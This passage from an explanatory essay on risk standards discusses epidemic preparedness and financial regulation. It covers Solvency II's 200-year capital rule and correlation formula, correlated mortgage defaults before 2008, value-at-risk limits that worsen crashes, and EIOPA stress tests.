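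The team also left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, so the curve describes epidemics that medicine cannot stop. This makes it a poor forecast of deaths but a reasonable starting point for deciding how much medicine to prepare. Extra hospital beds and vaccine factories also have an advantage over a levee, because they still save lives when a pandemic is worse than planners expected.

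Knowing the odds of an epidemic has not made countries good at preparing for one. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries by their readiness for epidemics, put the United States first and Britain second. Both then had more COVID-19 deaths per capita than many lower-ranked countries. An engineer can calculate how much water a culvert will carry, but nobody had tested whether the plans and facilities that earned points in the index would reduce deaths.

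### Financial crises

Solvency II, the European Union's insurance rules since 2016, bases capital requirements on a 200-year return period. An insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of possible years. An insurer that held exactly this much for 30 years would have a 14% chance of at least one year that wiped out its capital.

Nobody has 200 years of comparable prices and claims, so the rules use standard shocks instead. One is a 39% fall in the price of shares listed in developed countries. The insurer calculates its loss from each shock and then combines the losses with a formula that allows for how likely they are to happen together. For two losses *A* and *B* with correlation *r*, the capital needed is

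√(*A*² + *B*² + 2*rAB*)

If each loss is €100 million and the correlation is 0.25, the insurer needs €158 million. If the two losses always occurred together, it would need €200 million. The standard therefore depends on the correlation as well as the size of each shock.

Banks had made this kind of mistake before 2008. They and the agencies that rated their investments assumed that people in different places would mostly stop paying their mortgages for unrelated reasons. Suppose a bank owns a security backed by 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and loses money only if more than 15 of them default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 27,000. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 10 chance that house prices fall across the country, and that each mortgage has a 23% chance of default if they do and a 3% chance if they don't. The average chance of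 default is still 5%, but the chance of a loss is about 1 in 10.

The statistician Nate Silver reported in 2012 that Standard & Poor's had given its top-rated bundles of mortgage debt a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years, and that about 28% of them defaulted.

Banks also estimated risk from short, calm periods. Their main measure was value at risk, the loss that they expected to exceed on only one day in a hundred, and many calculated it from a few recent years of prices. In August 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, said that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily losses followed a bell curve, even a move of eight standard deviations would not be expected once in the age of the universe, so the bank's model was wrong.

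A longer record would not have solved the problem, because traders react to the rules. American banks had to hold $4 of capital against $100 of ordinary mortgages but only $1.60 if they held the same $100 as top-rated securities. This gave them a reason to turn mortgages into securities, which made the rating agencies' errors much more costly. Strict rules in one place moved the risk to another, much as terrorists switch targets when one is better protected.

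Limits on value at risk can also make a crash worse. Suppose a bank may risk losing no more than $10 million on all but the worst 1% of days. If prices typically move by 1% a day, it can hold about $430 million of investments. When the typical move doubles to 2%, the bank must sell half of them. One bank can do this without trouble, but if every bank has the same limit, they all sell at once, which makes prices move even more and forces the banks to sell again. Jon Danielsson and other economists warned regulators of this in 2001.

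Financial crashes fall between floods and terrorism. Traders adapt to rules as attackers adapt to defences, but traders are trying to make money, and most of them lose it in a crash. Regulators can also see banks' accounts, whereas security services must guess much of what attackers are planning. A return period is therefore more useful for finance than for terrorism, provided regulators keep checking how firms respond to it.

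European regulators have built one such response into the insurance rules. The 39% shock shrinks by up to 10 percentage points after share prices fall, so that insurers do not all have to sell in a falling market. The limit will rise to 13 points on 30 January 2027. In 2024 the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, tested 48 insurers against a severe economic shock. Their combined capital fell from about 222% of the requirement to 123%. That was still enough, but the test covered only the shock that EIOPA chose.

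The same rules include a design pandemic. Life insurers must hold enough capital to cover a year with 1.5 extra deaths per 1,000 policyholders, which the rules treat as a 1-in-200-year event. On Marani and colleagues' figures, a pandemic of that intensity would occur roughly every 150 years. The two estimates are fairly close, given that people with life insurance tend to be healthier than the world's population.
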